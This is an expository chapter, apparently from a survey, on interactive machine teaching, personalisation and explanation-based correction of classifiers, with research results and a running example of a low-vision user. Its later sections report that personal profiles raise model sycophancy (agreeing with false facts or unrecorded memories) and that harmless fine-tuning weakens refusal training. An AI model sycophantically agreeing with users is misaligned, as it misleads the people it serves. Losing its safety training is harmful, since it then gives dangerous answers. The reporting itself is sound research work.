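Build Your Own Classifier, or BYOC, avoids some of these difficulties by asking about a real example instead of an abstract criterion. Bohra, Verkes and colleagues (2023), in *BYOC*, designed it for people who want to sort text in their own way, for instance by separating important emails from unimportant ones. The user first states the purpose, names the classes and can describe each one briefly. Training then goes through one email at a time:

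1. The system shows the email, and a language model asks a question about it, giving its reason for asking.
2. The user answers, and the model asks further questions, three per email in the study.
3. The model predicts the class and explains its prediction.
4. The user enters the correct class and corrects the explanation if necessary.
5. The model rewrites the class descriptions to include what it has learned.

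In one example, a doctor's email recommends a treatment and invites the user to book an appointment. The model asks whether health emails are important, and then whether other appointments are too. The user replies that all her appointments are important. The model later uses this rule to classify an invitation to a call with her academic adviser as important. The user can edit the finished descriptions, which are the only information the model receives about her when it sorts new emails.

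Bohra and colleagues tested BYOC with 30 people, who each trained it on ten of their own emails and tested it on ten others. The table shows how many test emails each method classified correctly.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's initial descriptions | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 71.0% |
| Also the ten labelled emails | 74.7% |
| Also the user's explanations | 74.7% |
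| Also the questions and answers | 76.7% |
| BYOC's class descriptions | 90.0% |
| One small model trained on everyone's emails | 78.3% |

Only 36% of the emails were important, so calling every email unimportant would have been right about 64% of the time. 90% is a large improvement on that. Adding the raw questions and answers to the prompt improved accuracy by only 2 points. Most of the gain came from condensing everything into descriptions. The study didn't test descriptions written from the labelled emails alone, so it doesn't show how much of BYOC's success depends on asking questions.

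Users also labelled the test emails after training. Several said the questions had reminded them of cases they had forgotten. The questions may also have changed what users considered important, which would make their later labels fit the descriptions better.

Participants rated the experience 8.6 out of 10, although one called the questions tedious. Bohra and colleagues recruited them through personal connections and paid them, which may have raised the ratings. Answering 30 questions seems reasonable for a filter someone will use every day, but too much for Marta's council letters.

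### Teaching under time pressure

In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (2023), Tegen, Davidsson and Persson studied people teaching a classifier under time pressure, which BYOC's users didn't face. Eighteen volunteers taught the classifier to tell cats from dogs using one, three, six or nine simultaneous streams of images, with four seconds for each set of images. Once the classifier had enough data, it marked its guess on each image, and the volunteer could change the guess.

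In the machine-teaching condition, people saw every image and decided which labels to change. If they left a guess alone, the classifier trained on it as if they had confirmed it, even if they had run out of time. The other condition added active learning, so the system showed only the images it was unsure about, on average 62% of the total. It chose fairly well, since 85% of its guesses were correct on the images it hid, compared with 64% on those it showed.

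With one stream, machine teaching alone did as well as the combined method or slightly better, because people had time for every image. As the number of streams grew, machine teaching alone became steadily less accurate on new images, while the combined method's accuracy stayed fairly stable. Filtering the images let people concentrate on the ones where they could help most.

Tegen and colleagues also ran both methods with simulated users who never made mistakes. With one and three streams, the results were similar to those with people. With six, the simulated users did better at first, but people caught up towards the end. With nine, people's labels were much less accurate, and both methods did worse with people than with simulated users. A test with only perfect simulated users would therefore have missed the effect of overloading people.

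The study covers one easy task and one simple algorithm. Participants always tried machine teaching first at each level, so practice may explain part of the combined method's advantage.

### How often language models ask, and what they gain

Chatbots often ask users too few questions. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models from 2025 or earlier on ten sets of problems, telling them to find out how a simulated user wanted the answer explained. The models could ask up to five questions but averaged about 1.5. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), the resulting answers suited the user less well than those the same model gave without trying to personalise them.

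Models that asked more questions tended to do better, but the gain per question was about four times as large for Gemini models as for Claude models, with OpenAI's models in between. When Li and colleagues made the models ask a fixed number of questions, raising that number improved the fit on social reasoning but worsened it on mathematics and some science problems.

Personalising also made the answers less accurate. Models solved 65.2% of the problems without personalisation, 61.8% when they received the user's full preferences at the start, and 60.1% when they had to ask for them. Most of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from the conversation.

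Bose and colleagues used some of the same problems to test a system called CAPE, which first learns from other users which preferences tend to go together. It then asks the user five questions, updates its estimate after each reply, and predicts preferences it hasn't asked about. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

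CAPE scored between 77 and 87 on the four sets of problems. A baseline that assumed each user had average preferences scored between 72 and 82 without asking anything. Five questions added only 4 to 6 points, or about one point per question. As with PassCal, most of the benefit came from knowing about other people.

Choosing the questions carefully helped even less, since five well-chosen questions worked as well as six random ones. The way a system learns to ask can matter more. A language model trained by trial and error, with a reward only for the final answer, did worse than the average-preference method on three of the four sets. In one example, the model asked eight users the same first three questions, and each user answered four of its five questions by saying they had no strong preference. The simulated users cared about only two to four things per problem, so most questions were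 likely to be about something else.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that simulated users with more hidden preferences generally required longer conversations, and that models still satisfied them less often. Real users may be even harder to satisfy than simulated ones.

### Whether people tolerate the questions

A short round of questions doesn't seem to bother people much. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. This group rated the effort of answering at only 2.8 out of 7 and the usefulness of the questions at about 8 out of 10. They were also somewhat more satisfied with the assistant than the other group (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7) and asked for fewer changes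 based on personal taste.

But people who had answered questions also checked the responses less, spending 55 seconds on average reading each one, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. Zheng and colleagues had planted a mistake in two of the three responses that each person received. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct responses (76% against 61%), so the questions made them more willing to accept advice in general.

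People missed mistakes most easily in the parts that the assistant had asked about. For example, after a user said they wanted to install a lock themselves, the assistant might recommend a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the user needed it within one. People accepted 60% of responses with this kind of mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was in a part that no question had covered. The experiment can't show whether the questions themselves reassured people or people relaxed because the recommendation matched their preference. The decisions were also imaginary, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money.

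Horvitz's calculation should therefore include the user's reduced scrutiny as a drawback of asking. If the assistant asks Marta whether she wants one-sentence summaries and then gives her one, she may be less likely to notice that it has the wrong day for the repair. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own answer more thoroughly wherever it has asked a question. For Marta's letters, this would mean comparing the day in the summary with the day in the letter before reading the summary out.

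## How people teach, and how to test a model adapted to one person

A system that chooses its questions well can still learn little if the person gives it poor examples, and most people have never taught a model. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, had 100 crowdworkers teach a recogniser to tell apart three similar objects from their homes, such as spice jars. The instructions asked for a recogniser that would work for anyone, anywhere and at any time. Participants took 30 photographs of each object to teach the recogniser and tested it with 15 more. They then taught and tested it again from scratch.

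The table shows how many of the 100 people varied each aspect of their photographs in the first round.

| What they varied | When teaching | When testing |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the object in the picture | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Background | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |
| Nothing | 23 | 30 |

Most people understood that variety helps, but only 11 varied all four aspects when teaching. Some of those who varied nothing believed a model learns best from nearly identical pictures. Others assumed the model could read the labels on the packets, and a few opened a container and photographed the contents as well.

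People rarely tested difficult cases. Their test photographs were less varied than their teaching photographs, perhaps partly because they had fewer of them. An easy test also gives a teacher no reason to improve anything. When asked what they would do differently, 22 people said they would change nothing. Their recognisers scored 0.98 out of 1 on their own test photographs, compared with an average of 0.75 for the whole group. These people may have taught well or chosen easy tests, and we can't tell which from the study because everyone supplied their own test.

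Participants had to take the same number of photographs of each object, so the study offers little evidence about whether people would balance the numbers themselves. But 47 people varied their pictures for some objects and not for others. If Marta films her grinder in three rooms and her pepper mill only on the kitchen counter, the app may learn to associate the counter with the pepper mill.

### Whether teachers improve

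In the study by Hong and colleagues, a second attempt didn't help on its own. The average score was 0.746 the first time and 0.749 the second, although participants expected a bonus for doing better. Fewer people varied the background on the second attempt, perhaps because they wanted their teaching photographs to match their test photographs.

In a smaller study, *How do People Train a Machine?* (Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2021), 12 people thought aloud as they taught a neural network to recognise sketches. Their strategies differed widely. The variety of their drawings affected how well the network did, and so did the order, especially early on.

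People seem to improve at teaching when they can see what each example changes and can predict how the learner will behave. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) had 800 crowdworkers teach a program the borders between coloured regions on 12 small maps. Each person could click on eight points per map. After each click, the program redrew its estimate of the borders and showed a score. Half the people taught a nearest-neighbour program, which gives every spot the colour of the closest taught point. The other half taught a decision tree, which divides the map with a series of if-then rules. Nobody received an explanation of either program.

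With the nearest-neighbour program, people did no better on the first map than a computer clicking at random. They began to beat it on the second map when the screen showed their earlier clicks, but only on the seventh when it didn't, and they kept improving after that. With the decision tree, people beat random clicking from the start but showed no clear improvement with practice.

Like the nearest-neighbour program, a recogniser based on prototypes picks whatever is closest. But its embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, so Marta can't look at a map to see where her examples fall, and she needs another form of feedback.

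*Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) describes an app, MYCam, that gives such feedback. After each photograph, the app alerts the user if the object is cropped, too small or blurred, or if the user's hand is in the picture. After 30 photographs, it reports how much the background, distance and viewpoint varied, and the user can keep the set or start again. Twelve blind people tried it at home. They cropped the object less often and took more varied photographs, and many chose to teach an object again after hearing the report. Recognisers trained on the new sets worked better on other people's photographs, though the gains were uneven and the backgrounds became less varied. Many participants found the process tedious.

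Training the teacher is another option. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, trained novices to give a robot better demonstrations of simple movements. Measured by how accurately the robot learned the skill, their teaching improved by 79% on average, and by 64% on skills the training hadn't covered. The improvement on new skills suggests the novices had learned something general about teaching.

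Even so, a model can test well on a class while relying on the wrong part of the picture. *Exploiting and Guiding User Interaction in Interactive Machine Teaching* (Zhou, 2022) shows a model that correctly identified a cup with about 70% confidence while its heat map highlighted the person's masked face. Zhou's system, LookHere, uses the teacher's hand, holding or pointing at the object, to work out which part of the picture to learn. In a study with 12 non-experts, models taught without this help chose the right class 85% of the time but scored only 0.14 out of 1 for marking where the object was. With LookHere, the figures were 82% and 0.61, and teaching took 104 seconds instead of 67. Marking the objects by hand afterwards took 20 minutes or more. Marta should therefore test her kettle away from the wall tiles, in case the model has learned the tiles instead.

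### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the app shows Marta an 80% probability that a jar contains salt and prompts her to say how sure she is. She can't tell, so she repeats the app's figure. Her answer adds no new information, but if the app treats it as independent evidence, it multiplies its own odds of 4 to 1 by her odds of 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, describe this as double use of data. It leads to overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training examples. The model shows the user such a pattern, the user repeats it, and the model becomes more confident in it.

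Their remedy assumes that the user combines what the system showed her with what she already knew, following the rules of probability. The system can then divide out its own contribution:

user's own evidence = odds of her answer / odds the system showed her

If Marta answers 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, her own evidence is 4/4 = 1, and the app's estimate stays at 80%. If she answers 90%, or 9 to 1, her own evidence is 9/4 = 2.25. The app multiplies its odds of 4 by 2.25 and gets 9 to 1, which matches her answer. Treating her answer as independent of the app's estimate would give 36 to 1, or 97%.

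Daee and colleagues tested this with 48 people, three of whom they excluded. Participants judged how likely each of 70 words was to help predict the star rating of a kitchen product review. The sliders for their answers started at zero for 23 people and at estimates that a model had learned from 500 reviews for the other 22.

The model's average squared error on new reviews was 1.835 without people's judgements. Judgements from people who had not seen the model's estimates lowered the error to 1.749. Judgements from people who had seen them lowered it to 1.744, and to 1.705 after the correction. The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people, including the ten who said they hadn't paid much attention to the estimates.

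The model's estimates seem to have influenced people's answers. The model gave the word "heavy" a 20% chance of being useful. People who saw this estimate answered 36% on average, while those who didn't answered 52%. Some of the difference may be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number just seen. Anchoring doesn't follow the rules of probability, so the correction can only partly allow for it.

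An app could avoid the problem by asking Marta for a label before showing its guess. But that would take more of her time, and in this study the best predictions came from showing the estimates and correcting for them. The classifier in the experiment by Tegen and colleagues treated silence as agreement, and the app should at least avoid doing that with Marta.

Daee and colleagues also warn that if users keep adjusting a model in response to its results on a test set, that set becomes another training set. Checking whether Marta's teaching worked therefore requires examples that had no part in it.

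### A test for one user's adaptation

A fair test of Marta's app could work as follows:

1. **Keep later inputs aside.** Marta teaches the app in March, and the test uses a random sample of what the camera sees in April. Photographs from a single afternoon share the same light and background, so they make the test too easy. Marta, or a sighted helper where she can't tell, labels the April sample before hearing the app's answers.
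2. **Run three systems on the same inputs.** These are the adapted app, the base model and a simple personal baseline, such as always giving Marta's most common answer.
3. **Check the old abilities again.** The app repeats a fixed set of tasks that it could do before the teaching, which reveals catastrophic forgetting.
4. **Repeat the test for many users.** The results should include the spread between users and the scores of those it serves worst, as well as the average.

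The sample has to be random because Marta's corrections cover only the mistakes she notices. It should also include objects she never taught, or the test will miss false alarms.

The simple baseline shows how much the elaborate part of a method contributes, which in PassCal's case turned out to be little.

In the invented results below, five people each tested their app on 200 later inputs.

| User | Base model | Simple personal baseline | Adapted model | Change from base model |
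|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 74% | 84% | +14 |
| B | 72% | 80% | 82% | +10 |
| C | 78% | 81% | 86% | +8 |
| D | 80% | 88% | 88% | +8 |
| E | 60% | 62% | 50% | −10 |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | +6 |

The average gain is 6 points, but E, who was already the worst-served user, now has an app that is wrong half the time. The gap between the best- and worst-served users has grown from 20 points to 38. The simple baseline's average gain is 5 points, and it makes nobody worse off and does as well as the full method for D. Pooling all 1,000 inputs, instead of scoring each user separately as ORBIT does, would hide these differences between users.

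The system could switch E back to the base model. To make that choice fairly, it needs another set of E's inputs, separate from the teaching examples and the final test. Otherwise it would pick the model that did better on the final test and then report that same score, which chance may have inflated.

Results for one person are also noisy. Suppose that on 50 test inputs, the adapted app fixes six of the base model's errors and introduces two new ones, a gain of 8 percentage points in accuracy. If the teaching had no real effect and each of the eight changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would still occur 29% of the time. Marta may need to label several hundred inputs before the test can show that the app has improved for her. A developer will therefore usually learn more from a moderate number of inputs from each of many users.

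### Why simulated users aren't enough

Testing many real people is expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to play the user. In Gröner and Chiou's June 2026 comparison, an assistant seemed to learn from simulated edits but not convincingly from human ones. When editing summaries for children, the simulated users produced texts averaging 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people. The simulated users' texts also had a less varied vocabulary and scored as easier to read.

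GPT-4o played both the assistant and the simulated user. This may have made the task easier, since the assistant only had to learn the preferences of a copy of the same model. After one edit, the assistant did not improve any further over the remaining 19 summaries.

The study also gives reason to doubt the usual measure of success, which is how much people edit. People rated how appropriate each summary was before editing it, and these ratings were only weakly related to how much they then changed (a correlation of −0.32, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). A method that reduces editing may therefore do little to make people more satisfied.

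One weakness of the human experiment is that Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people for leaving the first summary unchanged, which they took as a sign of low effort. A real assistant would have to serve such people too, and they would give it even less to learn from.

The same doubts apply to learning from questions, since the results for REVOIR and CAPE also come from simulated users. Such tests show that a method can learn from someone who has stable preferences and expresses them thoroughly. They don't show how much a tired person would gain, and they can even rank the methods wrongly. Simulation can still rule out methods that fail under these easy conditions, with little effort. Gröner and Chiou used their simulation to decide which conditions to test on people. They also made their simulated users more realistic by having them decide whether a summary needed changes before rewriting it.

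### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

Testing the app on Marta's April photographs would show whether it has become better at her tasks, but adaptation can also cause harm that this test would miss. One such harm is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, distinguishes three forms of sycophancy, which are accepting a false fact, confirming a memory that the assistant doesn't have, and giving in to an exaggerated value claim. If Marta writes "As I told you last week, the repair is on Tuesday" and the assistant has no record of this, it should tell her so.

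The evidence that personalisation increases sycophancy is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and the rate rose in all 14 models tested. The effect was weaker when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the question. Conversation related to the user's persona, without a profile, raised the rate by about 2 percentage points.

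But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalisation did not generally increase agreement on exam questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. It made no significant difference in eight of nine models on philosophy questions and seven of nine on law. The models became less accurate when users stated an opinion, with or without personalisation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement, though Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it was bad at building profiles.

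These results can be compatible. Exam questions have definite answers, so a profile may influence the model less, and a test on a single model can easily miss a small increase. The consistent rise across 14 models makes it likely that profiles increase agreement in some situations. A developer can check this by having simulated or real users state the same mistakes with and without their profile in the prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also suggests leaving the profile out when a task calls for correcting facts or disagreeing with the user.

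### Wrong facts and weaker safeguards

A profile can also lead to factual errors when the user hasn't said anything false. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) attributes these errors to an overlap between the model's representations of the user and of facts. Information about the user then pushes the answer towards something that suits them but is incorrect. For example, if Marta's profile includes her love of Italy, an assistant might credit an Italian with a Frenchman's invention, although it would answer correctly for anyone else.

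The paper introduces PFQABench, a test set for such errors. Testers can make the same check with any set of factual questions by running them with and without the profile and counting the answers that are right without it but wrong with it. Li and colleagues found a fall in accuracy in *PrefDisco*, which suggests that the loss can be noticeable.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests, even when the new examples are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on school mathematics, sentiment labels and computer code. Attempts to get harmful answers then succeeded more often, and more often still when the training data included some harmful examples. The paper treats the loss as a form of catastrophic forgetting and tries to prevent it with methods designed for that problem.

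Filtering the training data won't solve this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters can catch openly harmful examples but let through harmless ones that weaken safety. The paper also cites research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a small part of the weights, which could explain why safety training is so easily weakened. A log of Marta's shortened council letters would contain nothing suspicious, so a developer who fine-tuned on it would need to repeat the safety tests afterwards. Prototypes, rule overlays and saved text don't carry this risk because they leave the model's weights unchanged.

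### What personal parameters can reveal

Anything a system stores about a person may reveal other things about them. A list of taught classes that includes an insulin pen suggests diabetes, and PassCal's property weights may indicate what a person finds physically difficult. Anyone with access to the stored data can make these inferences without any special technique.

Facts in a model's weights are harder to see, but they aren't necessarily safer. If an edit has stored a user's hobby there, as in Huang and colleagues' work, anyone who obtained the edited model could ask it about the hobby. Someone who also had the original weights could subtract them to isolate the personal change, although recovering the fact from that change might be difficult.

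It is less clear how much an outsider could recover from parameters that weren't designed to answer such questions, like the weights of a model fine-tuned on someone's letters. A developer could test this by giving the adapted model to people who don't know the user and counting how many private facts they can extract. The developer would also need to run the test on the base model for comparison, because a guess that someone likes music will often be right without any leak.

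The teaching examples may reveal more about a user than anything the system learns from them. A photograph of a coffee grinder can also show a letter on the table or another person in the room, and a blind user may not know that either is in the picture. MYCam sent users' photographs to a server because its researchers found that training on the phone wasn't yet good enough. Find My Things shows that a phone can compute prototypes, so for this kind of teaching the photographs may never need to leave the phone.

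## Correcting the model's reasons as well as its answers

Confirming the label "kettle" won't stop Marta's app from relying on the wall tiles behind the kettle. The photograph shows both, so a model can get the label right by relying on either.

A very small model shows the problem. Suppose the app computes the probability of "kettle" as

p = σ(w₁·shape + w₂·tiles − 2)

Here "shape" is 1 if the photograph contains the kettle's shape and 0 if it doesn't, "tiles" works the same way, and σ is the S-shaped function used in PassCal. Every training photograph contains both the shape and the tiles, or neither. The table shows the probability of "kettle" for three possible pairs of weights.

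| Weights (shape, tiles) | Kettle and tiles | Neither | Kettle on the table | Tiles alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3, 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4, 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The three models agree on every training photograph, so labels on those photographs can't distinguish between them. Marta could photograph the kettle in other places, but she already knows that the tiles are irrelevant, and telling the app so might save her the work.

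### Editing the words behind a decision

Reasons are easiest to correct in text, where a feature is often a word that the user can read and judge. *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) describes an email program that sorted messages into folders and showed the ten most important words behind each choice. Users could correct the folder, add or delete words, and give words more weight. The program started with 50 sorted emails, and 43 students had 40 minutes to improve it using 50 new ones.

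The study had usable data for 30 students. For 60% of them, the classifier that learned from word changes beat a baseline that learned only from the correct folders. The effect on individual classifiers ranged from a loss of 46 percentage points to a gain of 54. The average benefit was tiny, with mean accuracy on other emails at 30% with word changes, 28% with the students' folder corrections alone and 29% for the baseline.

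One reason was that the classifier had seen so few emails that changing the weight of a single word could move most of the inbox to another folder. The program marked each moved email in red, and 12 students complained about these mass changes, which Stumpf and colleagues call a "wall of red". The students were also sorting strangers' emails, and they chose the original owner's folder only 64% of the time. Several asked for a complete list of the words that each folder depended on.

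*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that provides such a list. In explanatory debugging, the system explains its predictions and the user corrects it by editing the explanation. For each message, EluciDebug shows which words affected the prediction and how strongly, how many messages each folder holds, and how the two combine into a probability. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each topic. Users can add words, remove them or drag the bars, and they can undo any change. Small arrows show how each change affects the predictions.

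Dragging a bar has a simple meaning in the classifier, which estimates how likely each word is under each topic:

P(word | topic) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the topic's training messages, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Suppose it uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and four of those occurrences are "goalie". The probability of "goalie" is then (1 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 0.10. If the user drags the bar up until p for "goalie" is 6, the probability becomes (6 + 4) / (15 + 40), or about 0.18.

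Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour to improve a classifier that separated hockey messages from baseball messages. It had been trained on only ten examples. Some people used EluciDebug, and the others used a version that only let them label messages.

| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 37 |
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 during the experiment | 0.85 | 0.77 |
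| F1 when every word in the labelled messages counts | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

EluciDebug's users built better classifiers than people who could only label messages, and scored 52% higher on the researchers' test of how well they understood them. They also made about 61 changes each to the words. But the label-only classifier could use just ten words at a time. When Kulesza and colleagues later removed this limit, the label-only group had the better classifiers, though it had also labelled almost four times as many messages. After the same number of actions, the label-only group was never ahead. Correcting reasons therefore seems most useful to someone like Marta, who will give only a little feedback. A person who can label hundreds of examples quickly may do better with labels.

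The gain in understanding was also uneven. EluciDebug's users scored 14.1 out of 16 on the role of words but only 1.8 out of 8 on the role of folder size, although the screen explained both.

### CAIPI: turning a reason into examples

A photograph has no list of words to edit, and a large neural network has no single weight for "tiles". CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting (2019) describe in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, avoids this difficulty by turning the user's objection into ordinary training examples. It therefore works with any classifier:

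1. CAIPI trains the classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It picks an informative unlabelled example, typically one that the classifier is unsure about.
3. The classifier predicts a label, and an explainer picks out the parts of the input that seem to have mattered most. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which runs the classifier on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results.
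4. The user sees the example, the label and the explanation. If the label is wrong, she supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not count.
5. For each marked part, CAIPI makes several copies of the example in which only that part differs. It can fill the part with random values, for instance, or borrow it from another example of the same class. Every copy keeps the original label.
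6. CAIPI adds the labelled example and the copies to the training data, retrains the classifier and returns to step 2.

For Marta, CAIPI would make copies of the kettle photograph with different walls and label every copy "kettle". Using walls from other kettle photographs wouldn't help, because those photographs all show the same tiles.

In the small model, such a copy has a shape value of 1 and a tiles value of 0. The model with weights 1 and 3 gives it a probability of only 0.27, so training has to change the weights. If the trained model gives the original and the copy the same score, then w₁ + w₂ = w₁, so w₂ is 0. Training pushes the weights in that direction, though it doesn't enforce this exactly.

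Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothes. They added a grey patch to a corner of each picture. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the network labelled 98% of the training pictures correctly but only 48% of the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture, with the patch varied, raised test accuracy to 82%, and adding five copies raised it to 86%.

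This experiment used simulated, perfect corrections for every training picture. It shows that the copies work, but not how many corrections a person would have to make. The type of classifier also matters. In another test, corrections clearly changed a classifier designed to rely on a few features, but had little effect on one that tends to spread its weights over many.

CAIPI also limits users to telling the model what not to use. Marta can rule out the tiles, but she can't tell the app to look at the spout. For this reason, Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid call the feedback "destructive" in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*.

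### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction directly into training. Their method needs a model for which a computer can calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, as it can for neural networks. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

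- **Right answers.** In the first term, yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for that class. The term is small when the model gives the correct classes high probabilities.
- **Right reasons.** A_nd is 1 if the user has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities, added up over the classes, respond to a small change in that feature. The term grows when the model is sensitive to something the user has ruled out, and unmarked features don't affect it.
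- **Small weights.** The last term, which is common in machine learning, discourages large values of the model's weights θᵢ.

In the kettle example, all three models score 0.13 on the first term for a photograph of the kettle with the tiles. If Marta marks the tiles, the squared sensitivity to them is 5.2 for the model with weights 1 and 3, 0.58 for weights 3 and 1, and zero for weights 4 and 0. Her marking therefore makes it possible to distinguish the models during training without a photograph of the kettle anywhere else.

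The setting λ₁ determines how much the user's marks count. Developers normally choose such a setting by testing accuracy on held-out examples, but if those examples also show the tiles, a model that uses the tiles will score better. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is far too high, the model ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

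A similar test used handwritten digits with misleading grey patches. Without the penalty, the network labelled 55% of the test digits correctly. With the penalty and the patches marked, it labelled about 96% correctly, matching the same network trained on digits without patches.

Marking every example would be a lot of work, but marking a small share may be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny artificial images that either of two rules could classify. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5%, to make the network switch rules. When they included marked images in every step of training, 50 were enough.

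The same paper also suggests a method for when nobody knows the right reasons in advance. The computer trains a model, marks the features that model was most sensitive to as irrelevant, and trains another model to avoid relying on them. After a few rounds, a person can choose among several models that are about equally accurate for different reasons. On the digits with patches, one extra round was enough to produce a model that ignored the patches.

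### Correcting a pattern with a sentence

Marta would struggle to mark tiles in a photograph because of her low vision, but she could easily say "wall tiles". *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lets people correct an image classifier in words. The system shows images of one class, with those the classifier got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other. The user looks for a difference and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

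CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same embedding space, measures how well each image matches the user's phrase. The system splits the images at a threshold for this match and shows a score for how well the phrase separates the mistakes from the correct answers. The user can try other phrases until the score is good.

To correct the classifier, the system splits the training images of that class in the same way, into D₁, which match the phrase, and D₂, which don't. It then retrains the last layer to minimise

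max(L(D₁), L(D₂))

where L is the average error measure on each group. Ordinary training can neglect a small group because it hardly affects the overall average. Here the group with the larger error determines the result, so the classifier can't do well by relying on a pattern that works for only one of them.

Lee and colleagues tested Clarify with 26 non-experts, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two image collections, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the classifier separates water birds from land birds but partly relies on the background. In CelebA, it recognises blond hair but is misled by the person's gender. The table shows accuracy on the group each classifier identifies least accurately, such as water birds on land, with average accuracy in brackets.

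| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% (96.0%) | 31.1% (95.4%) |
| Ordinary, with balanced classes | 48.6% (95.2%) | 65.8% (93.4%) |
| Clarify, average non-expert | 69.8% (84.1%) | 83.7% (93.2%) |
| Clarify, best non-expert | 82.5% (90.7%) | 88.8% (92.9%) |
| With group labels for the images | 81.3% (88.1%) | 89.2% (91.8%) |

On CelebA, a few words helped almost as much as detailed group labels. The Waterbirds result is less impressive, because the worst group gained about 6 points but average accuracy fell by 12. The figures for non-experts also use each person's best phrase, which Lee and colleagues picked by measuring accuracy on the worst group. A real user could judge phrases only by the score on the screen, and many of the other phrases, such as "eyes" or "people", named nothing useful.

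The researchers themselves then used Clarify on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They found 31 mistaken patterns. In one, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the affected images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Clarify wouldn't yet help with the kettle if every photograph of it shows the tiles. The app would make no mistakes for Marta to describe, and there would be no photographs without tiles to give more weight to. She would first have to add a few taken elsewhere.

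### How explanations affect the person teaching

Seeing a model's reasons can also change how people teach it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) warns that explanations can make people rely on a model too much or trust it less.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, found signs that showing explanations to people teaching a model has both good and bad effects. They analysed data from 36 people who taught a model to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. A third only gave labels, a third also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation of how much each feature contributed to it. Each person answered 20 questions for a barely trained model and 20 for one with more training.

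The explanations made no significant difference to how much the models improved. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, explanations helped people who knew the task well give better labels, but made people who knew it less well more likely to accept wrong predictions. People who saw explanations also appropriately trusted the barely trained model less and the mature one more. With only 12 people in each group, these differences are uncertain.

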